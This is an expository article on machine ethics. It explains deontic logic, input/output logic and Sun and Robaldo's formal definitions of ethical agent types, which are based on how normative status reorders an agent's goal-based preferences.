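# Machine ethics through deontic logic: how an agent's reasoning about norms and its way of revising preferences fix its ethical type

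## Obligations, desires and the logic of norms

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to give machines ethical principles, or a procedure for finding them, so that they can settle ethical questions themselves. One line of work in the field uses logic to define an agent's character. Suppose an artificial agent has an obligation to work this afternoon and wants to swim. A dutiful agent works and a selfish one swims, but those two words don't tell a programmer what the agent should do when two duties clash, when it has already broken one, or when its duties favour neither of two options. The character has to be specified exactly enough that the behaviour follows from it. Sun and Robaldo asked in 2015, in *Logic and Games for Ethical Agents in Normative Multi-agent Systems*, how to characterise ethical types formally. Their answer, which Sun developed further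 in a doctoral thesis, combines a logic for working out obligations with a rule for how those obligations reorder the agent's preferences.

### Explicit ethical agents

The definition of machine ethics above comes from Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, and Sun (2016) adopts it in *Logic and Games of Norms*. It excludes many machines that do good or harm. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four types of agent. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to varied situations and can work out a reasonable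 resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

An agent that derives its duties from stored norms is an explicit ethical agent. Moor thinks this is the right kind to aim for, because full ethical agents may never exist and implicit ones are not enough. Moor answers the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics by pointing out that a chess program also lacks consciousness, yet plays well because it gets the right information and processes it properly. The analogy is somewhat weak, since chess has an agreed standard of winning. Moor accepts that people disagree about ethics, and proposes to judge a robot mainly by the justifications it gives for its decisions. This suits a logical approach, where anyone can inspect the derivation behind a verdict.

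Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Sun and Robaldo's agents have features of both. They reason explicitly about their norms, but their designer fixes in advance how much those norms count against their desires. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the typology's value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

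### Standard deontic logic

An agent needs rules of inference to get from principles to verdicts. Deontic logic, the formal study of reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition, provides them. It started as a branch of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace it to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright, who built on the idea that something is obligatory when its absence is not permitted.

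This work produced standard deontic logic, which adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*". By definition, *p* is forbidden when O¬*p* holds and permitted when O¬*p* does not hold.

The operator gets its meaning from possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could be. Every world has at least one ideal alternative, a world where things are as they ought to be, and O*p* is true at a world when *p* holds in all of its ideal alternatives. So it can be true that the agent ought to work even while the agent is swimming, provided it works in every ideal alternative to the actual afternoon. Two axioms do most of the work:

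- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*)
- D: ¬(O*p* ∧ O¬*p*)

Under axiom K, if an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if the agent ought to work, and it ought to be that the agent switches its phone off if it works, then the agent ought to switch its phone off. Axiom D excludes conflicting obligations. It holds because every world must have at least one ideal alternative, and no world can contain both *p* and ¬*p*. Another rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory, which sounds odd but is harmless here.

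### The neighbours puzzle

An agent that sometimes puts its desires first will sometimes break its obligations, and it then needs to know what it ought to do next. Rules for this situation are contrary-to-duty obligations, which van der Torre and Tan define as obligations in force only if another obligation has been violated. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how badly standard deontic logic copes with them. The puzzle has four sentences:

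1. John ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
4. John does not go.

In ordinary English these are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. A formal version should keep both properties. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, work through three translations, using a variant about a man who should not eat fast food. Applied to the neighbours, with *h* for "John goes to help" and *t* for "John tells them", they look like this:

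| Sentence | Inconsistent | Redundant rule for staying | Redundant rule for going |
|---|---|---|---|
| John ought to go | O*h* | O*h* | O*h* |
| If he goes, he should tell | O(*h* → *t*) | O(*h* → *t*) | *h* → O*t* |
| If he stays, he should not tell | ¬*h* → O¬*t* | O(¬*h* → ¬*t*) | ¬*h* → O¬*t* |
| He does not go | ¬*h* | ¬*h* | ¬*h* |

In the inconsistent version, O*h* and O(*h* → *t*) imply O*t* by axiom K. John does not go, so ¬*h* and ¬*h* → O¬*t* imply O¬*t*. Axiom D rules out having both O*t* and O¬*t*.

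Moving the rule for staying inside the operator removes the contradiction but makes the rule trivial. John goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell" is true in all of them, and so is "if he does not go, he burns their house down". The duty to go would make anything obligatory on condition of not going. The remaining translation makes the other conditional trivial, because *h* → O*t* is true whenever *h* is false, as it is here, whatever John's duties are.

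A better formalization makes both conditionals necessary, □(*h* → O*t*) and □(¬*h* → O¬*t*), where □ means "in all worlds". The set is then consistent and its members are independent. But John in fact stays at home, so O¬*t* holds. Together with O*h*, this implies that John turns up unannounced in the ideal worlds, which is plainly not what the four sentences mean.

Part of the trouble is that the standard system only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal, and can't rank the non-ideal ones as better or worse. In 1969 Bengt Hansson replaced this division with a ranking. In the neighbours example, the ranking from best to worst is go and tell, go without telling, stay and keep quiet, stay and tell. The conditional obligation O(*t* | *h*) is true when *t* holds in the best of the worlds where *h* holds. This handles the three norms well, but the difficulty returns when John asks what to do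 now. He could conclude that he ought not to tell, from the rule for staying and the fact that he stays, but he could equally conclude that he ought to tell, from the rule for going and his duty to go. Allowing both inferences puts John in a dilemma that nobody sees in the original story, so a logic has to restrict one of them.

### Conflicts between duties

Wanting to swim is not an obligation, so axiom D doesn't affect the case of the working agent. But if the agent has also promised a friend to go swimming, it ought to work, O*w*, and it ought to swim, O*s*. It can't do both, so *w* → ¬*s* holds in every world, including the ideal ones. K then gives O¬*s*, which contradicts O*s* under D, so standard deontic logic rules out this conflict of obligations.

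Yet organisations as well as people often face conflicting obligations. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite the bank-transfer network SWIFT, which American anti-terror law required to disclose certain customer information that European law required it to keep confidential. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, conclude that the early systems are unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they rule out such conflicts. They also call the name "standard" deontic logic a misnomer, since few people still treat the system as a standard.

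Deleting D does not help much, because a world may then have no ideal alternatives. Every statement holds vacuously in all of them, so a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Some logicians instead drop the principle that separate obligations to do *x* and to do *y* imply an obligation to do both. This prevents a conflict from making everything obligatory, but it also blocks good arguments. John Horty gives the example of Smith, who ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and who ought not to fight. Smith clearly ought to perform the service, but deriving that conclusion requires combining the two obligations.

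Another school holds that duties never really conflict, and that ranking the apparent duties will show which one binds. Sun illustrates this with a puzzle from Jörg Hansen. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink, your best friend tells you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink if you go. Your mother outranks your friend, who outranks the acquaintance, so at the party you should drive and refuse the drink. Most people see this at once, but a formal procedure that gets it right in general has proved hard to find. Ranking also can't settle every case, since a person who has made the same promise to each of two identical twins, and can keep only one, has no reason to rank either promise higher.

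### Jørgensen's dilemma

A more basic objection is that norms have no logic. An argument is valid when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. An order such as "John, leave the room!" is neither true nor false, so it seems unable to serve as a premise or a conclusion, or to contradict another order. Yet people constantly reason from orders and rules, and notice when two of them conflict. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen set out this problem in 1938, and it is known as Jørgensen's dilemma.

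The usual solution is to separate the norm from a statement about it. The order to John has no truth value, but the statement "John ought to leave the room" is true or false given the orders in force, so deontic logic can work with such statements. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that standard semantics adopts this solution but then leaves out the norms. Whether John ought to leave depends on whether somebody with authority told him to, and a model containing only better and worse worlds cannot represent that.

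One family of logics therefore represents norms as explicit rules. A norm becomes a pair (*a*, *x*), read as "given *a*, *x* is obligatory". The statement that *x* is obligatory according to these norms and these facts is true or false, but the norm itself is neither. Input/output logic, the version Sun and Robaldo use, treats the norms as a device that takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

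Sun counts the neighbours puzzle among the problems that logics with explicit norms solve, but grants that several logics based on possible worlds solve it too, so the puzzle alone is not a reason to prefer explicit norms. A more practical reason to use them when building agents is that a designer can add a norm, delete it or rank it above another without rebuilding a whole ordering of worlds. The agent can also keep a record of a norm it has broken, which a list of its current obligations might not include.

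### Utility and lexicographic ordering

None of this yet decides between working and swimming. An agent may correctly derive that it ought to work and go to the lake anyway. Its desires need a representation too, and the usual one is utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies the agent's own goals. Sun and Robaldo attach a weight to each goal and add up the weights of the goals that an outcome satisfies. (Sun's thesis has a cruder version, in which each agent has one goal and gets 1 if it comes true and 0 if not.)

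Say the agent gives weight 2 to swimming and weight 1 to being outdoors. A swim in the lake then has utility 3, a walk has 1, working in the garden has 1, and working in the office has 0. Only the two kinds of work fulfil the obligation. A lexicographic ordering ranks options by one criterion first and uses the other only to break ties, in the way a dictionary looks at the second letter only when the first letters match. The agent can apply it in either direction:

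- Duty first, then utility: garden, office, lake, walk.
- Utility first, then duty: lake, garden, walk, office.

With the same obligation and the same desires, one agent works in the garden and another swims. No gain on the lower-ranked criterion can make up for a loss on the higher-ranked one. Even if the weight on swimming rose from 2 to 2,000, the duty-first agent would still prefer the office to the lake.

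This strictness can cause problems. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have a similar structure: a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey orders unless that conflicts with the ban on harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of these duties. Moor points out that a robot assistant following them to the letter might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans carry some risk of harm. The top criterion would nearly always override the owner's orders.

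### Where character could sit

For Sun and Robaldo, an agent's character depends on the choice of logic and the procedure that reorders its preferences. Sun later derived six types from this combination. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues base an agent's character on how it resolves conflicts among its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. For Emiliano Lorini, character is a matter of degree and depends on how strongly moral values weigh in the agent's preferences. The slides *Ethical Judgment of Agents Behaviors in MAS* (2021) place it in an explicit ethical theory that a designer can replace with another.

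## How an agent works out its obligations with input/output logic

An agent that ranks its options by duty, even if only to break ties, has to know what its duties are. Sun and Robaldo's agents work out their duties with input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in *Input/output logics* (2000). Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, call its semantics operational because "obligatory" gets its meaning from a procedure. When the facts meet a norm's condition, the procedure adds that norm's obligation to the output.

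In input/output logic, an agent uses logic only to derive the consequences of the facts before applying the norms, and then the consequences of the results. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, compare logic in this role to a "secretarial assistant" for the norms.

### Four ways of getting from facts to obligations

Consider a household robot with three norms:

- (*ann*, *cook*): if Ann comes to dinner, the robot ought to cook.
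- (*ben*, *cook*): if Ben comes to dinner, the robot ought to cook.
- (*cook*, *wash*): if the robot cooks, it ought to wash up.

The simplest operation, out1 or "simple-minded output", has three steps. The robot draws all the logical consequences of the facts, collects the obligations that its norms attach to them, and draws all the consequences of those obligations. If Ann is coming, the robot ought to cook. It does not yet have a duty to wash up, because the third norm applies only if the robot actually cooks, and so far it only has a duty to cook.

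Suppose the robot knows that Ann or Ben is coming, but not which. Neither "Ann comes" nor "Ben comes" follows from this, so no norm applies and the robot has no duty to cook. That is a poor result, since it ought to cook in either case.

The second operation, out2 or "basic output", fixes this by reasoning through cases. It uses complete sets of statements, which describe a possible situation in full by settling every question. (The set of all formulas also counts as complete, so there is always at least one to use.) The robot applies its norms to every complete set that contains the facts and keeps only the obligations that result every time. In each of these situations Ann or Ben comes, so the robot ought to cook. It still has no duty to wash up, because in some of them it doesn't cook.

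With out3, "reusable simple-minded output", obligations can serve as inputs. The robot enlarges its set of facts until it contains all its own consequences and everything the norms yield from it. If Ann is coming, the duty to cook becomes an input and triggers the duty to wash up. If the robot knows only that Ann or Ben is coming, that fact triggers neither duty. The last operation, out4 or "reusable basic output", combines reasoning by cases with the reuse of obligations as inputs.

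| Operation | Duties if Ann comes | Duties if Ann or Ben comes |
|---|---|---|
| out1 | cook | none |
| out2 | cook | cook |
| out3 | cook, wash up | none |
| out4 | cook, wash up | cook, wash up |

Let *G* be the set of obligatory norms and *A* the set of facts. Cn(*A*) is the set of everything that follows from *A* in propositional logic. *G*(*A*) is the set of all *x* for which *G* contains a norm (*a*, *x*) whose condition *a* is in *A*. The symbol ⋂ stands for the intersection of the listed sets.

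- out1(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))
- out2(*G*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*G*(*V*)) : *A* ⊆ *V*, *V* complete}
- out3(*G*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*G*(*B*)) : *A* ⊆ *B* = Cn(*B*) ⊇ *G*(*B*)}
- out4(*G*, *A*) = ⋂{Cn(*G*(*V*)) : *A* ⊆ *V* ⊇ *G*(*V*), *V* complete}

None of the four operations automatically turns a fact into an obligation. If Ann comes to dinner, it does not follow that she ought to come. Makinson and van der Torre also define versions that include the facts in the output, but for out2 and out4 this turns the norms into ordinary if-then statements. A robot that is not cooking could then conclude that Ann and Ben ought not to come.

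### The derivation rules

The operations also correspond to rules for deriving new norms from old ones:

- Strengthening the input (SI): from (*a*, *x*) infer (*b*, *x*), if *b* implies *a*.
- Weakening the output (WO): from (*a*, *x*) infer (*a*, *y*), if *x* implies *y*.
- Conjunction (AND): from (*a*, *x*) and (*a*, *y*) infer (*a*, *x* ∧ *y*).
- Reasoning by cases (OR): from (*a*, *x*) and (*b*, *x*) infer (*a* ∨ *b*, *x*).
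- Chaining (CT, for "cumulative transitivity"): from (*a*, *x*) and (*a* ∧ *x*, *y*) infer (*a*, *y*).

The first three rules give out1. Adding OR gives out2, adding CT gives out3, and all five together give out4. Makinson and van der Torre proved that the match is exact: *x* is in the output for fact *a* just when the corresponding rules derive (*a*, *x*). The robot's duty to wash up when Ann or Ben comes takes three steps:

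1. (*ann*, *cook*) and (*ben*, *cook*) give (*ann* ∨ *ben*, *cook*) by OR.
2. (*cook*, *wash*) gives ((*ann* ∨ *ben*) ∧ *cook*, *wash*) by SI.
3. These two results give (*ann* ∨ *ben*, *wash*) by CT.

Some of the rules are open to dispute. By WO, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, which also arises in standard deontic logic. The paradox is less serious than it sounds, because the duty to mail the letter stays in the output and burning the letter doesn't fulfil that duty.

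CT has a more serious problem. Sun reports an example from Xavier Parent and van der Torre in which you ought to exercise hard every day and, if you do, you ought to eat heartily. CT yields a separate duty to eat heartily, which seems wrong for somebody who skips the exercise. Parent and van der Torre's alternative rule yields only a duty to both exercise and eat heartily, so the duty to eat stays tied to the exercise.

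### Conflicting norms

If two norms apply and their obligations contradict each other, the output implies every statement, so everything becomes obligatory. Makinson and van der Torre avoid this by reasoning with the maximal subsets of *G* whose output is consistent with a chosen set of constraints *C*. A subset is maximal if adding any other norm from *G* would break that consistency. There may be several such subsets. A cautious agent accepts only the obligations that all of them yield, while a bold agent accepts any obligation that at least one yields. Sun and Robaldo take the cautious option.

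If *C* is empty, the obligations only have to be consistent with one another. If *C* = *A*, they must also be consistent with the facts, which makes sense when nobody can change those facts any more.

The second setting deals with the neighbours puzzle. John's norms are (⊤, *h*), (*h*, *t*) and (¬*h*, ¬*t*), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, so the first norm is unconditional. John has not gone to help, and it is too late to go. The duty to go contradicts this fact, so (⊤, *h*) is removed. Of the two remaining norms, only (¬*h*, ¬*t*) applies, so John ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, which is the answer most people give.

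The method also gives a sensible result for the promises to the twins. The norms are (⊤, *x*) and (⊤, *y*), and *C* contains the fact that nobody can do both *x* and *y*. One maximal subset contains the first promise and the other contains the second. Both yield *x* ∨ *y*, so the cautious agent ought to keep one of the promises and may choose which.

One drawback is that the result can depend on how the norms are worded. Makinson and van der Torre give the example of a holiday cottage with two rules: there should be no fence and no dog, and if there is a dog, there should be a fence and a warning sign. Suppose the cottage has a dog. With *C* = *A*, the first rule is set aside, and the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign.

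If we split the first rule into "no fence" and "no dog", the ban on dogs drops out as before, but the ban on fences is consistent with the presence of a dog and now conflicts with the rule requiring a fence. One maximal subset yields "no fence" and the other yields "fence and sign". Their only shared consequence is that any fence must come with a sign. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this sensitivity is an advantage or a drawback. For a programmer it seems mostly a drawback, because splitting a rule into two apparently equivalent parts can change what the agent ought to do.

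### Ranking the norms at the party

Often a conflict has an obvious winner because some norms matter more than others. In Hansen's party puzzle, your mother's instruction is (*drink*, ¬*drive*), your friend's is (*party*, *drive*) and the acquaintance's is (*party*, *drink*). You are at the party. Under out3 the three norms together produce a contradiction: you ought to drive, you ought to drink, and the duty to drink triggers a duty not to drive. (Under out1 your mother's norm would never fire, and you would have a duty to drink and drive.) Any two of the norms are consistent, so there are three maximal subsets:

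| Norms kept | Resulting duties |
|---|---|
| Mother and friend | drive |
| Mother and acquaintance | drink, do not drive |
| Friend and acquaintance | drive, drink |

Parent (2011), in *Moral particularism in the light of deontic logic*, uses the ranking of individual norms to rank these subsets. Subset A is at least as good as subset B if, for every norm found only in B, some norm found only in A ranks at least as high. The agent then uses only the best subsets.

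At the party, "mother and friend" beats both "mother and acquaintance" and "friend and acquaintance", because your friend and your mother each outrank the acquaintance. So you ought to drive, and you have no duty to drink.

This answer is incomplete because you should also refuse the drink. None of the three norms has "do not drink" as its obligation, and none of the four operations lets you reason backwards from the duty to drive. A programmer can get the missing duty by writing your mother's instruction as an unconditional ban on the combination, (⊤, ¬(*drink* ∧ *drive*)). Together with the duty to drive, this ban implies that you ought not to drink.

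### The missing doctor's appointment

Before the ranking, Parent's original definition discards any maximal subset whose output is strictly contained in the output of another, to avoid losing obligations unnecessarily. Sun and Robaldo drop this filter because of this case. If I have a fever, I ought to go to my doctor. If I go to my doctor, I ought to make an appointment, and this second norm ranks higher. I have a fever and no appointment, and *C* = *A*, so the missing appointment is settled.

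Under out3, the operation Sun and Robaldo use for this case, the two norms together would require an appointment. That contradicts the facts, so each maximal subset contains only one norm. The fever norm yields a duty to go to the doctor. The appointment norm yields nothing, because its condition is not met. The filter therefore discards the appointment norm before the ranks are compared, and I ought to turn up without an appointment, which fulfils the less important norm by violating the more important one. Without the filter, the appointment norm takes priority because of its higher rank, and I have no duty to go. Sun and Robaldo think I should go to a hospital instead, although that doesn't follow from these two norms.

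Parent, by contrast, gives an example that favours the filter. You ought to go to a birthday party, and if you go, you ought to tell the organisers that you are coming. The duty to tell them ranks higher because they need an exact headcount, but it is settled that you don't tell them. You still ought to go if the filter is applied, but you have no duty to go if it isn't, which Parent finds counter-intuitive.

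The two cases have the same logical form, so no definition that depends only on form can give both preferred verdicts. A designer who agrees with both verdicts could still get them by ranking the norms differently, with attending the party above announcing it. The disagreement would then be about how much each norm matters.

The drinks party example is a better argument for Sun and Robaldo. "Drive" is strictly contained in "drive and drink", so Parent's filter would discard "mother and friend", the subset that ought to win. "Mother and acquaintance" would then win, so you ought to take the drink and leave the car. That puts the acquaintance's wishes ahead of your friend's, contrary to the ranking. Sun's thesis credits the simplified definition to a 2014 paper by Parent and van der Torre, so Parent seems to have later accepted it.

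### Negative and positive permission

Logicians long assumed that permission was just the absence of a prohibition, a view Broersen and colleagues call naive. Rule books also contain explicit permissions, and Sun and Robaldo's agents use both kinds of permission. Let *P* be the set of permissive norms, where (*a*, *x*) now means "given *a*, *x* is permitted", and let outp be the prioritised output just described.

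- *x* is negatively permitted if ¬*x* is not in outp(*G*, *A*, ∅).
- *x* is positively permitted if *x* is in outp(*G* ∪ {*q*}, *A*, ∅) for some permission *q* in *P*. If *P* is empty, *x* must be in outp(*G*, *A*, ∅).

The symbol ∅ means that *C* is empty. To test for positive permission, the agent treats an explicit permission as if it were an obligation and checks whether *x* follows. It may add only one permission at a time. In Sun's example, a man may date either of two women, but it doesn't follow that he may date both.

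Sun illustrates a second notion of positive permission with a code of two norms: people with a salary must pay tax, and people over 18 may vote. By the definition above, a person with a salary is not thereby permitted to vote, since having a salary doesn't imply being over 18. But a new law forbidding people with a salary to vote would clash with the existing permission whenever such a person was over 18. Under the second notion, this clash is enough to make voting permitted for people with a salary.

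Makinson and van der Torre suggest that one notion of permission suits a citizen, who wants to know whether an existing permission covers an action, and the other suits a legislator, who wants to know which prohibitions would make the code incoherent. Sun and Robaldo use the citizen's notion, which is the right one for an agent deciding what to do.

### The four grades of normative status

An agent chooses between strategies, and a strategy assigns true or false to every variable the agent controls. To grade one, the agent joins these choices into a single statement *s*. If it controls *work* and *radio*, for instance, working with the radio off is the statement *work* ∧ ¬*radio*. The grades, from highest to lowest, are:

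1. Mandatory: *s* is in outp(*G*, *A*, ∅).
2. Positively permitted: *s* passes the test for positive permission.
3. Negatively permitted: *s* passes the test for negative permission.
4. Prohibited: ¬*s* is in outp(*G*, *A*, ∅).

A strategy can have several grades at once. A mandatory strategy, for example, is also negatively permitted. Its normative status is the highest grade it has. (Sun and Robaldo's 2015 paper calls the grades moral, positively legal, negatively legal and illegal.)

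Sun illustrates all four with two agents who control one variable each. The first decides whether to work and ought to work, while the second decides whether to swim and has explicit permission to swim. Working is therefore mandatory, not working is prohibited, swimming is positively permitted, and not swimming is only negatively permitted. The permission gives swimming a higher status than not swimming, which is odd because permission to swim normally leaves people free not to. This difference will matter to any agent that prefers strategies of higher status.

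The definitions also mishandle settled facts, because they leave *C* empty. Suppose the agent with the fever controls only whether it goes to the doctor. The duties to go and to have an appointment are consistent with each other, so the agent keeps both norms even though it can't get an appointment. Going to the doctor then becomes mandatory under all four operations. Sun and Robaldo removed the filter to avoid this verdict, but it returns when the agent grades its strategies. Setting *C* = *A* in the definitions of the grades would prevent it under out3 and out4. Under out1 and out2, going to the doctor would still be mandatory, because the duty to go never triggers the duty to have an appointment, so nothing in the output contradicts the facts.

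### Why a mandatory strategy rules out the others

In the 2015 paper, every permission ranks strictly below every obligation. Under this assumption, if one of an agent's strategies is mandatory, all the agent's other strategies are prohibited. To prove this, let *s* be the mandatory strategy and *t* any other strategy of the same agent.

1. The two strategies differ on at least one variable, so *s* implies ¬*t*. The output contains all its own consequences, so it contains ¬*t* as well as *s*. Therefore *t* is prohibited, and it is not negatively permitted.
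2. The output is consistent, so it can't also contain *t*. Therefore *t* is not mandatory.
3. It remains to show that *t* is not positively permitted. If there are no explicit permissions, this follows from step 2. Otherwise, pick any permission *q* and any best subset *M* of the obligations. Let *M*⁺ be *M* together with *q* if their joint output is consistent, and *M* alone if it isn't. Then *M*⁺ is a maximal consistent subset of the norms with *q* added.
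4. *M*⁺ is also one of the best such subsets. Suppose a maximal subset *N* were better. *N* can't contain all of *M*, since it would then be *M*⁺ itself, so it lacks some obligation in *M*. Gaining *q* can't make up for this, because *q* ranks lower. *N* would therefore have to win on its obligations alone. Those obligations, extended if necessary to a maximal consistent set, would then beat *M*, but *M* was one of the best.
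5. The output of *M*⁺ includes *s*, hence ¬*t*, and it is consistent, so it doesn't include *t*. Positive permission requires every best subset to yield *t*. The argument works for any *q*, so *t* is not positively permitted, and "prohibited" is the only grade left. ∎

The assumption about ranks is necessary. Sun's thesis drops it and lets a permission outrank an obligation, in which case the permission works as an exception. Suppose drivers ought to stop at a red light, but a higher-ranked permission lets an ambulance on an emergency call drive on. Stopping is still mandatory for the ambulance, because whether an act is mandatory depends only on the obligations. Driving on is prohibited for the same reason, but it is also positively permitted, and its status is the higher of these two grades.

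Where the result holds, it makes the scale rather coarse. Suppose John has yet to decide whether to go to his neighbours and whether to tell them he is coming. Under out3 his norms yield duties to go and to tell, so doing both is mandatory and the other three strategies are prohibited. Staying at home without telling them therefore has the same status as staying at home after telling them to expect him, although the second is clearly worse and Hansson's ranking distinguished the two. The norm against telling them if he stays at home is never triggered, because his staying at home is still an option he is comparing and not yet a fact.

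### Norms that settle only some variables

A strategy is mandatory only if the norms settle every variable the agent controls. Take an agent that controls *work* and *radio*, and whose only obligation is to work. The output contains *work*, but neither *work* ∧ *radio* nor *work* ∧ ¬*radio*. No strategy is mandatory, even though working is obligatory. An explicit permission to play the radio improves the status of one strategy:

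| Strategy | Status without the permission | Status with the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Work, radio on | negatively permitted | positively permitted |
| Work, radio off | negatively permitted | negatively permitted |
| Don't work, radio on | prohibited | prohibited |
| Don't work, radio off | prohibited | prohibited |

Even this improvement is lost if the agent also controls whether the window is open and has a separate permission to open it. The agent can use only one permission at a time, so either the radio or the window always remains unsettled, and no strategy is positively permitted any more. An agent that controls dozens of variables, most of them morally indifferent, will therefore rarely have a strategy in either of the top two grades. Nearly all its options will be negatively permitted or prohibited.

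## Six ethical types defined by how norms reorder preferences

After an agent grades its strategies, a further step determines how much those grades count against its desires, and Sun identifies the agent's character with this step. In Sun and Robaldo's model, each agent first ranks outcomes by its own goals alone, then reorders that ranking according to the normative status of its strategies.

### Boolean games with weighted goals

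The initial ranking comes from a Boolean game, in which each agent has formulas as goals and sets the truth values of variables that it alone controls. The agents' chosen strategies together form a strategy profile, which gives every variable a truth value and so determines the outcome. An agent's goals can include variables that other agents control, so whether it achieves them may depend on what those agents choose.

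Harrenstein and colleagues introduced Boolean games in 2001 as contests between two players with opposite goals. *Boolean games revisited*, by Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues, extended them to any number of players, whose goals may overlap. Logic is useful here because it is brief. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of *n* prisoners either covers for the others or denounces them. Anyone who denounces goes free, and if nobody does, everyone goes free. A full table of payoffs for ten prisoners would have 1,024 entries, but each prisoner's goal fits on one line. If C*i* means "prisoner *i* covers for the others", the goal of prisoner *i* is: (C1 ∧ … ∧ C*n*) ∨ ¬C*i*.

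Players in these games get 1 if their goal comes true and 0 if it doesn't, which is too coarse for many moral conflicts. The prisoner example is hardly a dilemma, since denouncing always frees a prisoner and they all go free if they all denounce. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma needs four levels of utility, from best to worst: betraying a partner who stays silent, mutual silence, mutual betrayal, and staying silent while the partner betrays you.

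In *Boolean Game with Prioritized Norms*, Sun gives each agent a set of weighted goals instead. A weighted goal is a pair ⟨*x*, *m*⟩ of a formula *x* and a number *m*, and an agent's utility in a profile is the sum of the weights of its goals whose formulas are true in that profile. In one example, the first agent controls *p* and has the goals ⟨*p* ↔ *q*, 1⟩ and ⟨*s*, 2⟩. The second agent controls *q* and *s* and has the goals ⟨*p* ∧ *q*, 2⟩ and ⟨¬*s*, 1⟩. If all three variables are true, the first agent gets 3 and the second gets 2. The second agent can raise its utility to 3 by making *s* false, which cuts the first agent's utility to 1.

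Sun and Robaldo keep the weights but also list the strategies open to each agent, and call the result a proposition control game. An ordinary Boolean game lets an agent choose any combination of values for its variables, so the number of strategies doubles with each new variable. An explicit list can be much shorter, which makes some computations easier. Sun's thesis goes back to single goals worth 1 or 0. The six preference rules work with either kind of utility, although weights show differences between the types that would not appear with only 1 and 0.

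### The six preference rules

Let *s* and *s*′ be two strategy profiles, and let *u* be the agent's utility. "Status" always means the normative status of the agent's own strategy in a profile . Sun's thesis defines the types as follows:

| Type | The agent prefers *s*′ to *s* if |
|---|---|
| Amoral | *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*) |
| Selfish | *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*), or the utilities are equal and its status is higher in *s*′ |
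| Negatively impartial | its strategy is negatively permitted in *s*′ and prohibited in *s*, or its strategies fall on the same side of this line and *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*) |
| Positively impartial | its strategy is positively permitted in *s*′ and not in *s*, or its strategies fall on the same side of this line and *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*) |
| Social | its status is higher in *s*′, or its status is the same and *u*(*s*′) > *u*(*s*) |
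| Moral | its status is higher in *s*′ |

The selfish agent ranks options lexicographically, by utility first and then by duty, and the social agent reverses that order. The amoral agent considers only utility, and the moral agent only duty. The two impartial agents put duty first but judge it only as pass or fail, then rank the options within each group by utility. "Impartial" here does not mean treating people equally. The negatively impartial agent passes whatever the norms don't forbid, while the positively impartial agent passes only what it can derive with the help of an explicit permission.

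None of the rules depends on the status of other agents' strategies, so a social agent wants others to comply only if their compliance brings it utility. Sun defends this way of grading strategies with Kant's principle that ought implies can, since an agent can be responsible only for the variables it controls.

The drawback is that a group's duty may not bind any of its members. Suppose there is a fire and a norm requires at least one of two robots to call the fire brigade, (⊤, *a* ∨ *b*). Neither *a* nor *b* follows from *a* ∨ *b*, so neither robot has a duty to call, and staying silent is negatively permitted for each. If calling leaves a robot worse off, two social robots will both stay silent. Together they violate the norm, although neither has chosen a prohibited strategy. To prevent this, a designer has to give the duty to a particular robot.

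### The four types of 2015

Sun and Robaldo's paper has only four types, and two of their names are confusing. Their "amoral" agent ranks by utility and breaks ties by status, so it is the selfish agent of the thesis. Their "moral" agent ranks by status and breaks ties by utility, so it is the social agent. Their introduction describes an amoral agent as one that ignores obligations, but their amoral agent uses obligations to break ties. To fix this, the thesis renames these two types and adds an amoral agent that ignores its obligations and a moral agent that ignores its utility.

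The 2015 paper also gives each type its own version of input/output logic:

| Name in 2015 | Name in the thesis | Logic in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Selfish | out1 |
| Negatively impartial | Negatively impartial | out2 |
| Positively impartial | Positively impartial | out3 |
| Moral | Social | out4 |

Sun and Robaldo give the amoral agent the weakest logic because it wants as few obligations as possible. They give the moral agent the strongest because it tends to accept even slightly debatable rules of inference. They give the positively impartial agent out3 rather than out2 because out2 allows reasoning by cases, which they think involves too much uncertainty and vagueness for that agent.

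These reasons seem weak. The moral agent's logic also includes reasoning by cases, and it isn't clear why vagueness should bother one agent and not the other. A bigger problem is that the assignment confuses failing to recognise a duty with ignoring it. With out1, the household robot that knows only that Ann or Ben is coming concludes that it has no duty to cook. We would call somebody selfish if they saw that they ought to cook and went out anyway, but not if they couldn't work out that they ought to cook.

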